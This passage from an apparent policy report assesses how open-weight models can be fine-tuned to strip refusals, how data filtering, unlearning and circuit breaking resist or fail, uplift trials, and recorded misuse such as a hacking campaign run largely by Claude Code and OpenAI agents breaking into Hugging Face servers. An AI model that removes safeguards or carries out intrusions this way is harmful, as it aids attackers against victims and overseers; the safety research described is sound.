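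OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models. On most of the biology tests, at least one model that people could already download scored at or near the level of gpt-oss before fine-tuning. The fine-tuned version generally scored highest, but OpenAI hadn't fine-tuned the other models in the same way. A determined adversary could presumably have improved those models too, so the true lead was probably smaller than the measured one.

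### Hacking: almost no gain

For hacking, the researchers trained gpt-oss on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a contestant breaks into a deliberately flawed system to find a hidden piece of text. They then tested it on professional-level challenges it hadn't seen. Its score rose slightly, within the margin of error, and was still lower than o3's.

The experiments also used five simulated computer networks, four easy and one of medium difficulty. Solving one takes a sequence of steps instead of a single trick, which is closer to a real attack. No model, including o3, solved any of them without hints.

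Both causes of the gains in biology were missing in the hacking tests. The original gpt-oss never refused a request, so there were no refusals to remove. Browsing hardly helped: even after training, the model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and it found useful information by browsing in only 4%.

Any improvement therefore had to come from greater skill. Wallace and colleagues found that most of the failures had little to do with hacking. The model misjudged how long commands would take, made mistakes with its tools, overlooked hints, or gave up on a promising approach too early. These are failures of *general agentic skill*, the ability to carry out a long task by planning, acting and checking the results. OpenAI had trained gpt-oss extensively in this skill before release, so it isn't surprising that a comparatively small amount of extra practice on hacking puzzles changed little.

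The researchers tried other ways to improve the model's performance, and none raised its scores by more than four percentage points. An attacker could instead let the model try each task repeatedly. The researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. That might be practical for someone looking for flaws in a copy of a program on their own computer, but it would be a poor way to break into a live network unnoticed.

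If this explanation is right, small actors can't cheaply add the most important part of hacking ability to a model. They have to wait for a developer to pay for it and release the resulting model.

### How far the result still holds

Wallace and colleagues give several reasons they may have underestimated the danger. Their training data were fairly small and uneven, with many code-breaking puzzles but no previously unknown flaws in real software. They used simple tools, while other researchers have had better results from systems that divide a task among several copies of a model. More pre-training might also have restored knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out. Some of their results are uncertain by several percentage points, and most of the tests are harmless stand-ins for dangerous work. It would take trials with people to find out whether a higher score helps a novice in a laboratory.

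OpenAI also had an interest in the outcome, because the experiment helped it decide whether to release its own model. SecureBio's part in the biology tests gives some protection against bias, though OpenAI helped run them. Wallace and colleagues mention no outside partner for the hacking tests.

The larger problem is that open-weight models have improved. In August 2025, gpt-oss couldn't get through an easy simulated network without hints. Less than a year later, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5 did in AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company, without any malicious fine-tuning. The networks were different, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but it seems clear that newer open-weight models have much more of the general skill that gpt-oss lacked.

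We can't tell from the gpt-oss experiment how much fine-tuning would add to these newer models. It might still add very little, since their developers have also trained them heavily. But it could add more than it did in 2025, because a model that no longer wastes time or misuses its tools may benefit from specialised training.

The obvious solution is to repeat the experiment on each strong model before its release, but this has been rare. In an August 2026 review, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues wrote that they knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such a test before release. In November, Tse and colleagues called worst-case fine-tuning tests a necessary step for any open-weight release. DeepSeek has promised to test models with its service's filters switched off, but this is a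 weaker check because a model without filters can still refuse.

Testing each model before release would still leave a gap if developers only asked whether it was more dangerous than existing ones. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that a series of releases could each add a little risk until the total was high, without any one of them standing out. Ten releases that each raised some measure of danger by 5% would, compounding, raise it by 63%. This is an argument for setting an absolute limit as well as making the comparison with other models that DeepSeek's three levels rely on.

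### Safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning

A developer can also try to make the weights harder to misuse, but ordinary refusal training doesn't change a model very deeply. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research which found that fine-tuning usually leaves a model's underlying ability in place and adds a thin "wrapper" over it. More fine-tuning can then remove the wrapper.

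*Unlearning* is meant to do better by removing the knowledge itself from the model. Researchers measure how well it works by how many training steps it withstands, where each step adjusts the weights slightly after the model has seen a batch of examples. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) claimed in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that their method, TAR, produced safeguards that an adversary couldn't remove even after hundreds of steps.

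According to O'Brien and colleagues, other researchers later found that TAR struggled to resist fine-tuning and damaged the model's fluency and general abilities. Casper and colleagues describe the same pattern across the field. Researchers often report that their own defence survives thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but when others test these defences, the best last only several hundred steps.

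This difference shouldn't be surprising, because the people who design a safeguard test it against the attacks they have thought of, while an attacker can change the data, the settings or the whole method. Casper and colleagues note that a safeguard that seems robust against one kind of tampering can fail against another. A few months later, Tse and colleagues found that off-the-shelf safeguards typically fail across the range of changes that people can make to a model.

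*Circuit breaking* trains a model to scramble its internal processing when a harmful topic comes up. O'Brien and colleagues found that this protection quickly became ineffective when they trained the model on unrelated, harmless text. A company that adapted such a model for ordinary business might therefore remove the safeguard by accident.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

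Fine-tuning cannot expose knowledge that a model never learned. *Data filtering* removes dangerous material from a model's pre-training text.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this with models of 6.9 billion weights, which they trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. In the strictest version, they removed every document that contained terms related to biological threats, about 8% of the total. In a less strict version, a small classifier rechecked some of those documents so that harmless biology could stay. The term search and classifier together used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

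The usual exam for this kind of knowledge has four options per question, so guessing should score 25%, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a harder format, in which the model has to judge each answer without comparing the options. The filtered models did about as well as chance on the harder format, and their general knowledge didn't suffer noticeably.

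The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as long as the best safeguards that developers add after pre-training.

However, 10,000 steps cost very little money. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one such run costs about $50 in rented computing, and certainly less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues don't dispute the general point. Someone with the equipment and knowledge to run 100 steps can almost certainly run several thousand.

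They expect good training data to be the main obstacle. Their harmless stand-in data and its exam cost more than $200,000 to make. Dangerous data could be harder to produce, because few people have the expertise and most of them don't want to help. That would stop many small groups, but a well-funded organisation or state-backed team would have to collect the data only once before sharing the retrained model. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of a barrier the data would be.

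### Where filtering fails

A filtered model can still use information that somebody gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of scientific papers, and the filtered models answered them well when they could read the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking made the models worse at this, as intended, but no safeguard withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text.

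O'Brien and colleagues argue that this adds little uplift, because someone who can find the right paper can read it without a model. That is true of a trained biologist, but a novice might find the paper and not understand it, and could still benefit from a model that explains it. However, a model that knows nothing about a subject may, like a novice, be worse at searching for the right paper. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

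Training models on falsehoods didn't work either. O'Brien and colleagues generated incorrect documents about biological threats and added them to the training data, expecting to confuse the filtered models further, but the documents often increased the models' scores. One explanation is that the documents still contained the subject's vocabulary, which helped the models guess.

Filtering can remove precise scientific knowledge that appears in a small share of documents, but it doesn't reliably make a model less willing to produce abusive text. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because producing such text takes little specialised knowledge, so there is less to remove.

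OpenAI filtered harmful material out of the gpt-oss training data and roughly halved the text from several biology-related sources. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model with similar general abilities whose biology data hadn't been halved. This doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because halving the material is much milder than removing nearly all of it. Casper and colleagues conclude that whether filtering works may depend on the details of how a developer does it.

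Hacking may be harder to filter out of training data than biology, because attacking and repairing software draw on much the same knowledge. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question. It bears on what Tencent and Moonshot AI did in late 2026, when they reduced their models' hacking ability before publishing them. If they only trained the ability down after pre-training, past work on unlearning suggests that somebody could restore it. Leaving the material out of pre-training should make the ability harder to restore, but might also make the models worse at securing software.

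### Does filtering work better in larger models?

The evidence for filtering comes from small research models that are much cheaper to train than frontier models, so applying it to frontier models requires a large extrapolation. The trend is encouraging so far. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medical knowledge from models while keeping other biology. They chose medicine as a harmless substitute because they couldn't afford to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities.

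They removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, so they could cut a medical phrase out of an otherwise harmless page. In their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, this reduced medical ability about as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 7,000. Removing whole documents was like cutting it by a factor of about 30. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on two medical exams, knew slightly less biology, and showed no visible loss in other subjects. Both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models.

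The filtered models were also harder to retrain than an unlearned one. At the largest size, an attacker needed about 13 times as many tokens to restore medical ability after token removal as after unlearning. But DeepSeek's V3 has about 370 times as many weights as the largest model in the experiment. A much larger model might learn a subject from the few documents that a filter misses, so Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models will need more extensive filtering.

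Filtering has a commercial drawback because the developer also loses the ability, and doctors and security companies have good reasons to want a model that knows about viruses or software flaws. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by storing sensitive knowledge in separate parts of the model. During training, text on each sensitive subject, such as virology or hacking, updates its own small module. The developer can later remove most of an ability by removing its module.

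This would fit DeepSeek's plan to approve hosted models and downloadable weights separately. A company could train one model, offer the complete version to trusted customers through its own service, and publish the weights without the sensitive modules. In tests with models of up to 5 billion parameters, removing a module worked nearly as well as filtering the training data. However, Roland and colleagues tested resistance to fine-tuning with only about half a million tokens, roughly 1/600 of what O'Brien and colleagues used, and they expect that someone with much more data or computing could recover part of the removed ability.

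### Specialised biology models

All of these experiments concern general language models. Specialised biology models learn from protein or gene sequences rather than ordinary text, and they can predict, for example, how a mutation will change a protein. Scientists use them to develop drugs and vaccines, and the models' developers typically publish the weights. The models are small enough to run, share and retrain easily.

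Some developers already filter the data they train these models on. For example, the developers of Evo 2, a model of genomes, left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) tested how well this filtering held up when they fine-tuned a version of Evo 2 with about 7 billion weights.

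When they trained the model on most species in a group of closely related viruses, it took less than an hour on one data-centre chip to handle the species they had held back as well as it handled harmless sequences. More distant relatives were much harder. In one case, 2,000 training steps made no significant difference to how well it handled a related group it hadn't seen.

Wei and colleagues also tested whether Evo 2 could rank mutations by their measured effects. Retraining raised the agreement between its ranking and the laboratory results from 0.03 to 0.16, on a scale where 1 is perfect. That is still weak, but it brought Evo 2 close to a model whose developers hadn't filtered out these viruses. The retraining took about 29 hours of chip time, which would cost less than $90 at the rental prices that Denain and Wu use.

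Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering more directly by training the same kind of protein model with and without viral proteins. Comparing the two shows how much the filter removed. They did this at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights. The filtered models were worse than the unfiltered ones at predicting viral proteins and about as good on others. The effect was stronger in larger models, as it was in the language models.

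Fine-tuning on the missing proteins then restored the lost performance almost completely. The most expensive case cost between $47 and $79 and used less than half a percent of the computing needed for the original training. The cost rose with model size, from a few cents for the smallest models, so Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a substantial obstacle for much larger ones. But a specialised model doesn't need to be large to be useful.

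Data are less of an obstacle here too, because most of the relevant protein sequences are already public, whereas good written explanations of how to do something dangerous are scarce. The public availability of the sequences removes the protection O'Brien and colleagues relied on.

A small group might not need a released model, because it could train its own. The largest protein model in the experiment took about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, by the rule of thumb used for the decentralised training runs. That is roughly $13,000 of computing at Denain and Wu's prices, although the group would still need people who knew how to do it. The high cost of frontier training therefore gives no protection against a group training a model like this.

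The danger is easy to exaggerate. Maiwald and colleagues measured how well models predict viral proteins, and no test has yet connected that ability to helping someone cause harm. They trained each model only once, and they used a family of models that is relatively poor at viruses. A person would need considerable training to use the predictions and a laboratory to act on them, so these models would help Zhang's radicalised microbiologist much more than a novice or a gang of hackers.

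For this type of model, controlling data may be more useful than controlling weights. Maiwald and colleagues found that their models needed examples from a virus family to perform well on it, and didn't readily generalize from other families. Restricting access to new data on the most dangerous families could therefore limit what later models learn, though it would not affect sequences that are already public. The results from Evo 2 suggest that the restriction would also have to cover close relatives, since a model can learn a good deal about one species from related ones.

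## Trials of whether AI help lets novices do dangerous work

A model's answers are only useful to an attacker who can act on them. The molecular biologist Steph Guerra says in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that getting information out of a model is "one small step" on a long pathway. The attacker would also have to obtain materials, make and test the biological agent, turn it into a weapon and release it.

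Models were already very good at answering questions by early 2025. OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to a post by a researcher at METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. But a written test can't measure what happens when a beginner tries to use the answers in a laboratory.

Suppose an attack has five stages and a group has an independent 50% chance of completing each one. The group would succeed about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). An AI model that guaranteed success at two stages would raise that to 12.5%, four times as high. But if the group has no chance at one of the other stages, perhaps because nobody will sell it the materials, it will fail with or without the model.

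### How an uplift trial works

An uplift trial tests people instead of models. Researchers recruit volunteers about as skilled as the attackers they worry about and randomly assign them to use either AI and the internet or, in the control group, only the internet. Because the assignment is random, a large difference between the groups' results probably comes from the AI.

The volunteers can't make a real weapon, so they do harmless tasks that need similar skills, or write plans that nobody carries out. Researchers often report the result as a ratio:

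uplift = success rate with AI ÷ success rate without AI

A ratio of 1 means AI made no difference. A ratio of 2 could mean a rise from 2% to 4% or from 40% to 80%, so the starting rate matters too.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest published trial of this kind in a real laboratory, held near Boston in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions. Three of the five tasks formed a core series that stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a substitute.

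The volunteers had to work out how to do the tasks without being taught, and pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The AI group could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their safety classifiers. Staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each one came from.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This one-person difference is very weak evidence either way. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. With so few successes, they calculate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

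The AI group did somewhat better on smaller measures. For example, 68.8% of its members learned to keep human cells alive and growing, against 55.3% of the control group. Its members were also more likely to reach 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

After the results were in, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. This is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned in advance, and the range includes the possibility of no effect. The estimate is more useful as a rough upper limit, because it makes an average gain above 2.6 times unlikely for those models and users.

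In the control group, about one novice in fifteen completed the core sequence with only the internet and 156 hours in the laboratory. However, the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks, and never asked anyone to join the tasks into one continuous project. A secret group would have to find its own laboratory and materials and carry out the full tasks as one project.

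### Clumsy hands or bad advice

One explanation for the low success rates is *tacit knowledge*, the know-how that people gain by practice and find hard to write down. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests beginners learn some laboratory skills better by watching than by reading.

The models also gave bad advice. SecureBio, the nonprofit that helped test gpt-oss, worked with RAND to review the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examines a task that began with a decision people could make entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials for it. Only 12 of them succeeded, so most seemed to have failed at the hands-on work.

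But many of the 56 had asked for several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people made choices that could have worked. If 12 of those 29 succeeded, the success rate for the hands-on part was about 41%. That may be too high for novices in general, since people who choose correctly may also be better at laboratory work. Still, much of the failure came earlier, at a step where a better model could have helped. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes, and that the 2025 models handled badly worded questions much worse.

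Other SecureBio scientists go further and argue that inexperience offers poor protection. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) say that people lump together skills that take very different amounts of time to learn. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs years to learn to diagnose an unfamiliar failure. They point to high-school students who do competent laboratory work.

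Hong's trial partly supports them. More than half of the control group learned to grow cells, which experts had expected to be hard without a mentor, but very few people in either group completed the whole core sequence. The students in Jia's examples also generally have teachers, whereas a terrorist has to be careful about whom to ask for help.

### Larger gains on paper

Trials on a computer have usually found more uplift. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for some of them. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts without AI on three of the four problem sets where the two could be compared, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

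The models often did better alone than the novices did using them. So even on tasks that required no hands-on skill, people got less out of the models than they could have.

AI companies report their own trials in *system cards*, the documents they publish about a model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic asked people to plan, only on paper, how to acquire a biological weapon. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) lists uplifts of 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic released Opus 4 under stricter safeguards partly because of its result. These trials were small, and Zhang, Knight and colleagues describe earlier studies of this type as having perhaps eight to ten participants.

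The gap between roughly 2.5 times on paper and 1.4 times in the laboratory is mostly what one would expect. Language models write plans well, a person can copy their answers, and laboratory mistakes such as contaminating a sample don't lower a plan's score. The ratios are also hard to compare directly because the models, participants and scoring methods differed, and the uncertainty range of the laboratory estimate includes 2.5.

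Written trials don't always find uplift, either. RAND ran one with models from the summer of 2023 and found no significant difference between the plans of teams with and without AI. Gupta and colleagues report a much larger trial that Amazon has run since. Its 527 participants planned imaginary attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, and most played a lone attacker with $7,500. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used AI.

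An improvement counted as "material" only if it was statistically significant, was worth at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appeared both when people wrote a plan from scratch with AI and when they used AI to improve an existing plan. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Biology showed the least uplift, even though experts judged some of the model's biology instruction to be as good as an expert's. Amazon had an interest in the outcome because it was testing its own unreleased model, but it did report the radiological result. It says it added safeguards before release and that the model then passed a repeat of the test.

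### What the trials can miss

For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run uplift trials and listed nine problems. One is that researchers have to pick a route to test, and AI that doesn't help people along that route might still help them along another.

The trials also rely on students because real attackers don't volunteer, and students may be less motivated than attackers and give up sooner. A trial of novices gives little evidence about how much AI would help someone like Zhang's radicalised microbiologist, who could spot a wrong answer and ask a better question. Hong and colleagues suggest that this is one reason trained scientists seem to get more out of AI than their novices did.

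It is also hard to keep AI away from the control group, because volunteers can open a chatbot at home. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, notes that search engines now include AI answers in their results. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the devices they supplied. Only four people in the control group reported using AI occasionally, and leaving them out didn't change the conclusions.

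The AI can also change during a trial. Volunteers in Hong's trial gained access to GPT-5 on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, so the results reflect a mix of models. One of Paskov's interviewees noticed that a model began refusing more requests while his team was still designing its study.

Most of these problems would make a trial understate the danger. But volunteers know whether they are using a chatbot, and those who expect it to help might try harder, which would make the trial overstate the danger. System cards often leave out details such as how much time participants had, so outsiders can't tell which problems apply.

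Some researchers doubt that a trial should aim for a single number. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a small pilot study, recommends describing in detail how AI changes what people do. Such descriptions would help explain a result, as the reanalysis of Hong's transcripts did, but a government deciding whether to allow a release would still want to know roughly how much more often people succeed with AI.

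### What Aum Shinrikyo failed to do

Aum Shinrikyo is one well-documented case of a rich and determined group that tried to make biological weapons without AI. It grew out of a Tokyo yoga studio, and its leader, Shoko Asahara, came to believe that the group should hasten the end of the world. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* puts the group's membership in Japan at about 10,000 by 1995. The head of its biological programme had done doctoral studies in virology.

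As far as anyone knows, the group's biological programme didn't hurt anyone. The group released large amounts of material in and around Tokyo in the early 1990s, and members who accidentally breathed it in reported no ill effects. Its chemical programme did work, and the sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people and injured more than 6,000, according to Fox News.

People disagree about why the biological side failed. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led interviews with imprisoned members of the group, emphasises the lack of skill. In CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), he says that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe. The virologist in charge had no hands-on experience with bacteria.

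Bleek gives at least as much weight to the group's bungling. It had a short attention span and tended to skip over technical difficulties. In one case it tested its product on mice, which showed no ill effects, and released it anyway. More knowledge wouldn't have helped much there, because the group ignored a result it already had. A Lawfare summary of Danzig's report also blames secrecy and hierarchy, which can stop such groups from using materials they could easily obtain.

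The two explanations are hard to separate, since Bleek thinks the group would have failed for several other reasons even if it had overcome the first. A good AI model might have supplied some of the missing knowledge, but it would have helped less with a leader who started and stopped programmes on a whim.

Fear of the police also hindered the group. It avoided buying from legitimate suppliers, apparently because investigators could have traced the purchase, and it probably never had a dangerous strain. In 1990, after three of its leaders were arrested over a land fraud, it expected a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities. So deterrence affected even an apocalyptic cult, but only delayed it. Aum resumed its weapons work in 1992, and Bleek thinks getting away with its earlier crimes emboldened it.

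Aum Shinrikyo is one unusual case, so we can't infer from it how often other groups would fail. A future group might be better organised, and Aum kept trying until one of its weapons worked.

### From a test score to a working weapon

A model's passing a biology test doesn't show that a small group using the model could do what the test describes. Lag estimates for open-weight models rest on test scores, so they have the same limitation. In biology, a small group may not be able to use the ability until well after those estimates suggest.

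The difference is probably smaller in hacking, because in AISI's simulated networks the model carried out the attack itself and didn't depend on a novice to do laboratory work.

It could shrink in biology too, as models make fewer mistakes and people get better at using them. Machines may also take over some of the manual work. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn a written request into an experiment and run the equipment. People still built, restocked and repaired it, and it handled only DNA and RNA, not living cells. A small group is unlikely to own such a laboratory but might one day try to hire one, and the operator could then check what customers ask for.

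A large laboratory uplift might raise the overall danger by a smaller factor. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a future finding of fivefold uplift with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Their judgement deserves some caution, because they had expected 27% of Hong's AI group to complete the core sequence.

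Better trials would help, but they are slow. Hong's trial ended in August 2025, and its results came out in February 2026. That gap is longer than the time open-weight models usually take to match frontier models in general ability, so a model as good as the one on trial could be free to download before the results are published. A developer that wants a laboratory trial to inform its decision to publish weights would have to finish the trial before deciding, and until then its earliest warning is a test score.

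## Recorded misuse by criminals and extremists

Trials with volunteers can only estimate how much AI might help attackers. Police, companies and researchers have now recorded part of what some real attackers did with it. In most published cases, someone asked a hosted chatbot for help with an ordinary crime or a conventional attack. Altered open-weight models are very easy to get, but there is much less evidence of anyone using one to hurt people.

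### What models will tell a would-be terrorist

Tech Against Terrorism (2026), a British nonprofit, launched the pilot of its benchmark at the United Nations on 1 July. The group graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, and judged about a third of the answers usable. Testers asked each question once and did not try again if the model refused. A real plotter would probably be more persistent, so the group treats its figures as lower bounds.

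The group compared each answer with automated web search results on the same subject to judge whether it gave any uplift. Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer about explosives or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons that went beyond the search results, though this is a low bar because each model answered about 90 questions. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with about two-thirds of those about secrecy and planning, so developers seem to have built their safeguards around the questions they expected.

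The second edition, from October, was much larger. The group tested 162 models with 627 questions and ranked 134 of them, according to LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'* (2026). Only two passed, both made by Anthropic. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026) reports that three in five failed. The two figures are consistent only if the remaining models, roughly 50, received a grade between passing and failing.

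According to CBS News, a model failed if it gave one complete, specific answer on a mass-casualty subject or scored below 90 out of 100. Open-weight models with their safeguards intact scored about as well as hosted ones, but copies with their safeguards removed failed every time. One of Meta's small models, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 97 with its safeguards and about 3 without them.

These scores measure whether models comply with requests, and a model that complies can still give wrong answers. Tech Against Terrorism acknowledges that its benchmark doesn't measure whether a person could act on the answers.

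Hosted models did fairly well in the benchmark's second edition. The most popular ones consistently refused to help with weapons or attack plans, according to HeadTopics' *UN Group Warns Governments on AI Radicalization Risk* (2026), a news aggregator's summary. But on 18 November the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, reported that its investigators had got viable attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The investigators may have pushed the models harder than the benchmark tests did, but their result makes it hard to treat a high score as proof that a determined user will get no help.

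### Nearly 30,000 altered copies

Hugging Face is the largest public site for sharing models. Tech Against Terrorism counted more than 29,000 repositories (folders of files) there in late September 2026 that advertised models as uncensored or without safeguards. The computer scientist Stephen Casper told Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) that a keyword search finds about 15,000. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports more than 6,500 in July, based on the tags that uploaders attach. The dates differ, but most of the gap probably comes from what each count included.

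These figures don't give the number of distinct models, because several repositories can hold versions of the same one. They also don't show how many people downloaded the files, why they did so, or how good the models were. Uploaders choose the label and may exaggerate. Removing safeguards can also damage a model, and Tech Against Terrorism's director, Adam Hadley, accepts that this is a particular problem for the largest ones.

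The count does show that supply doesn't depend on a few uploaders. If Hugging Face deleted one copy, or the police arrested one person, thousands of others would remain.

HeadTopics reports that people now strip the safeguards from the latest, most powerful open models within three days of release, compared with more than three weeks in 2024. A small actor already waits about four months for an open-weight model to match the frontier in general ability. Spending three days removing the safeguards lengthens that wait by only 2% or 3%, compared with about a sixth for three weeks. A government can therefore plan as if a version without safeguards becomes available the day a developer publishes the weights.

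Yacine Jernite, who heads machine learning and society at Hugging Face, welcomed the benchmark but wants people to use it as one signal among many. He told CBS News that some of the report's recommendations are "incompatible with open research". The group wants public repositories to prohibit stripped models, although it opposes a ban on open models. Jernite argues that a stripped model is not necessarily harmful, because refusals can also block legitimate work. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, leading closed models misclassified the company's investigation as an attack and refused to help, so the company used Chinese open-weight models instead.

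That is a good argument for open-weight models but a weaker one for stripped models, since Jernite doesn't claim that anybody had altered the Chinese models that helped. Hugging Face's policy already forbids models designed for unauthorised access, and in early October the company removed an altered model that its uploader had marketed for cyberattacks. Stokel-Walker found others with similar marketing still available, and Hugging Face didn't explain why it had treated them differently.

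The two sides agree that AI developers should keep terrorist material out of training data. Jernite would rather press for this than restrict access to finished models, and Tech Against Terrorism also asks for it. Filtering might work less well here than it did for virology in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, because much of what a plotter needs, such as how to plan a journey or write a persuasive message, is ordinary knowledge that a developer couldn't remove without ruining the model.

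Tech Against Terrorism found only one case of extremists using a stripped model. A self-described National Socialist had given the model a persona and sold access for $14.88, a number neo-Nazis use as code. It answered questions about explosives and biological toxins. It is unclear how many people paid. A seller who takes payments is easier to trace than someone who downloads a file, so courts could plausibly deter this sort of business.

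### Hackers with a downloaded model and a hosted one

In October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike reported that hackers had used a DeepSeek model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. Ding and Anderson mention the finding in an article about open weights, but don't identify the attackers or explain how they used the model. DeepSeek also offers a hosted service, so the hackers may not have been running a downloaded copy.

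The number of countries targeted, fourteen, is a poor measure of the damage, because an attacker on the internet can try targets in many countries with almost no extra effort. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, so it has good access to evidence but also a reason to emphasise the threat. The case is reasonable evidence that criminals or spies find an open-weight model useful in live attacks, but it gives little indication of how much more they achieved with it.

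The best-documented hacking case involved a hosted model. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. It estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a handful of decisions. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting login details that did not work.

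Anthropic could see the requests, so its account of what the AI did is unusually detailed. But outsiders can't check most of it, and an AI company has some interest in describing its product as powerful. Claims that a government was responsible are even harder to check, because they rely on evidence that companies seldom publish in full.

If Anthropic is right that a state backed the group, it was not a small, scattered actor. But the campaign needed only accounts on a commercial service, not a frontier training budget or stolen weights. A criminal gang could buy the same accounts, although it would probably be worse at choosing targets and using what it stole. Because Anthropic hosted the model, it was able to detect the campaign, close the accounts and warn the victims.

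### Plots by individuals

Two works that present arguments about how terrorists will use AI also record several attacks and plots: CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (2026), by Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian, and Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious* (2026), an opinion article by Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies. The table also includes a British case from HeadTopics.

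| Case | Who | Route | What the AI reportedly provided | Basis for the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas car bombing, January 2025 | A lone attacker | ChatGPT | Help with building the explosive device | Police statements |
| Delhi bombing, November 2025 | A man with alleged links to al-Qaida's South Asian branch | ChatGPT, along with YouTube | Information on making an improvised rocket | Indian prosecutors' charge sheet |
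| School shooting in Canada, February 2026 | A lone attacker | ChatGPT | Unclear | Allegation |
| Alleged school plot in the UK, 2026 | A 13-year-old boy | Chatbots | Answers about mass-shooting scenarios | Findings after his arrest |

In these cases, it is fairly certain that the person consulted a chatbot, or at least that investigators think so. It is much less certain whether the chatbot made a difference. The Delhi suspect also used YouTube and might have learned the same things from videos alone. We can't tell what AI added without knowing how the attack would have gone without it, which nobody can observe in a single case.

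Accounts of the same case can also conflict. Casper mentions an attack in India, apparently the one in Delhi, in which people consulted models about making the poison ricin. Byman and Subrahmanian, citing reports of the charge sheet, mention only a rocket. Their account is closer to the evidence, but a charge sheet gives only the prosecution's case.

Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 public cases in which AI acted as an operational assistant in a plot or attack. The cases involve at least 11 AI tools and more than 70 deaths, or between two and three deaths per case. The death toll includes people who would have died without AI assistance.

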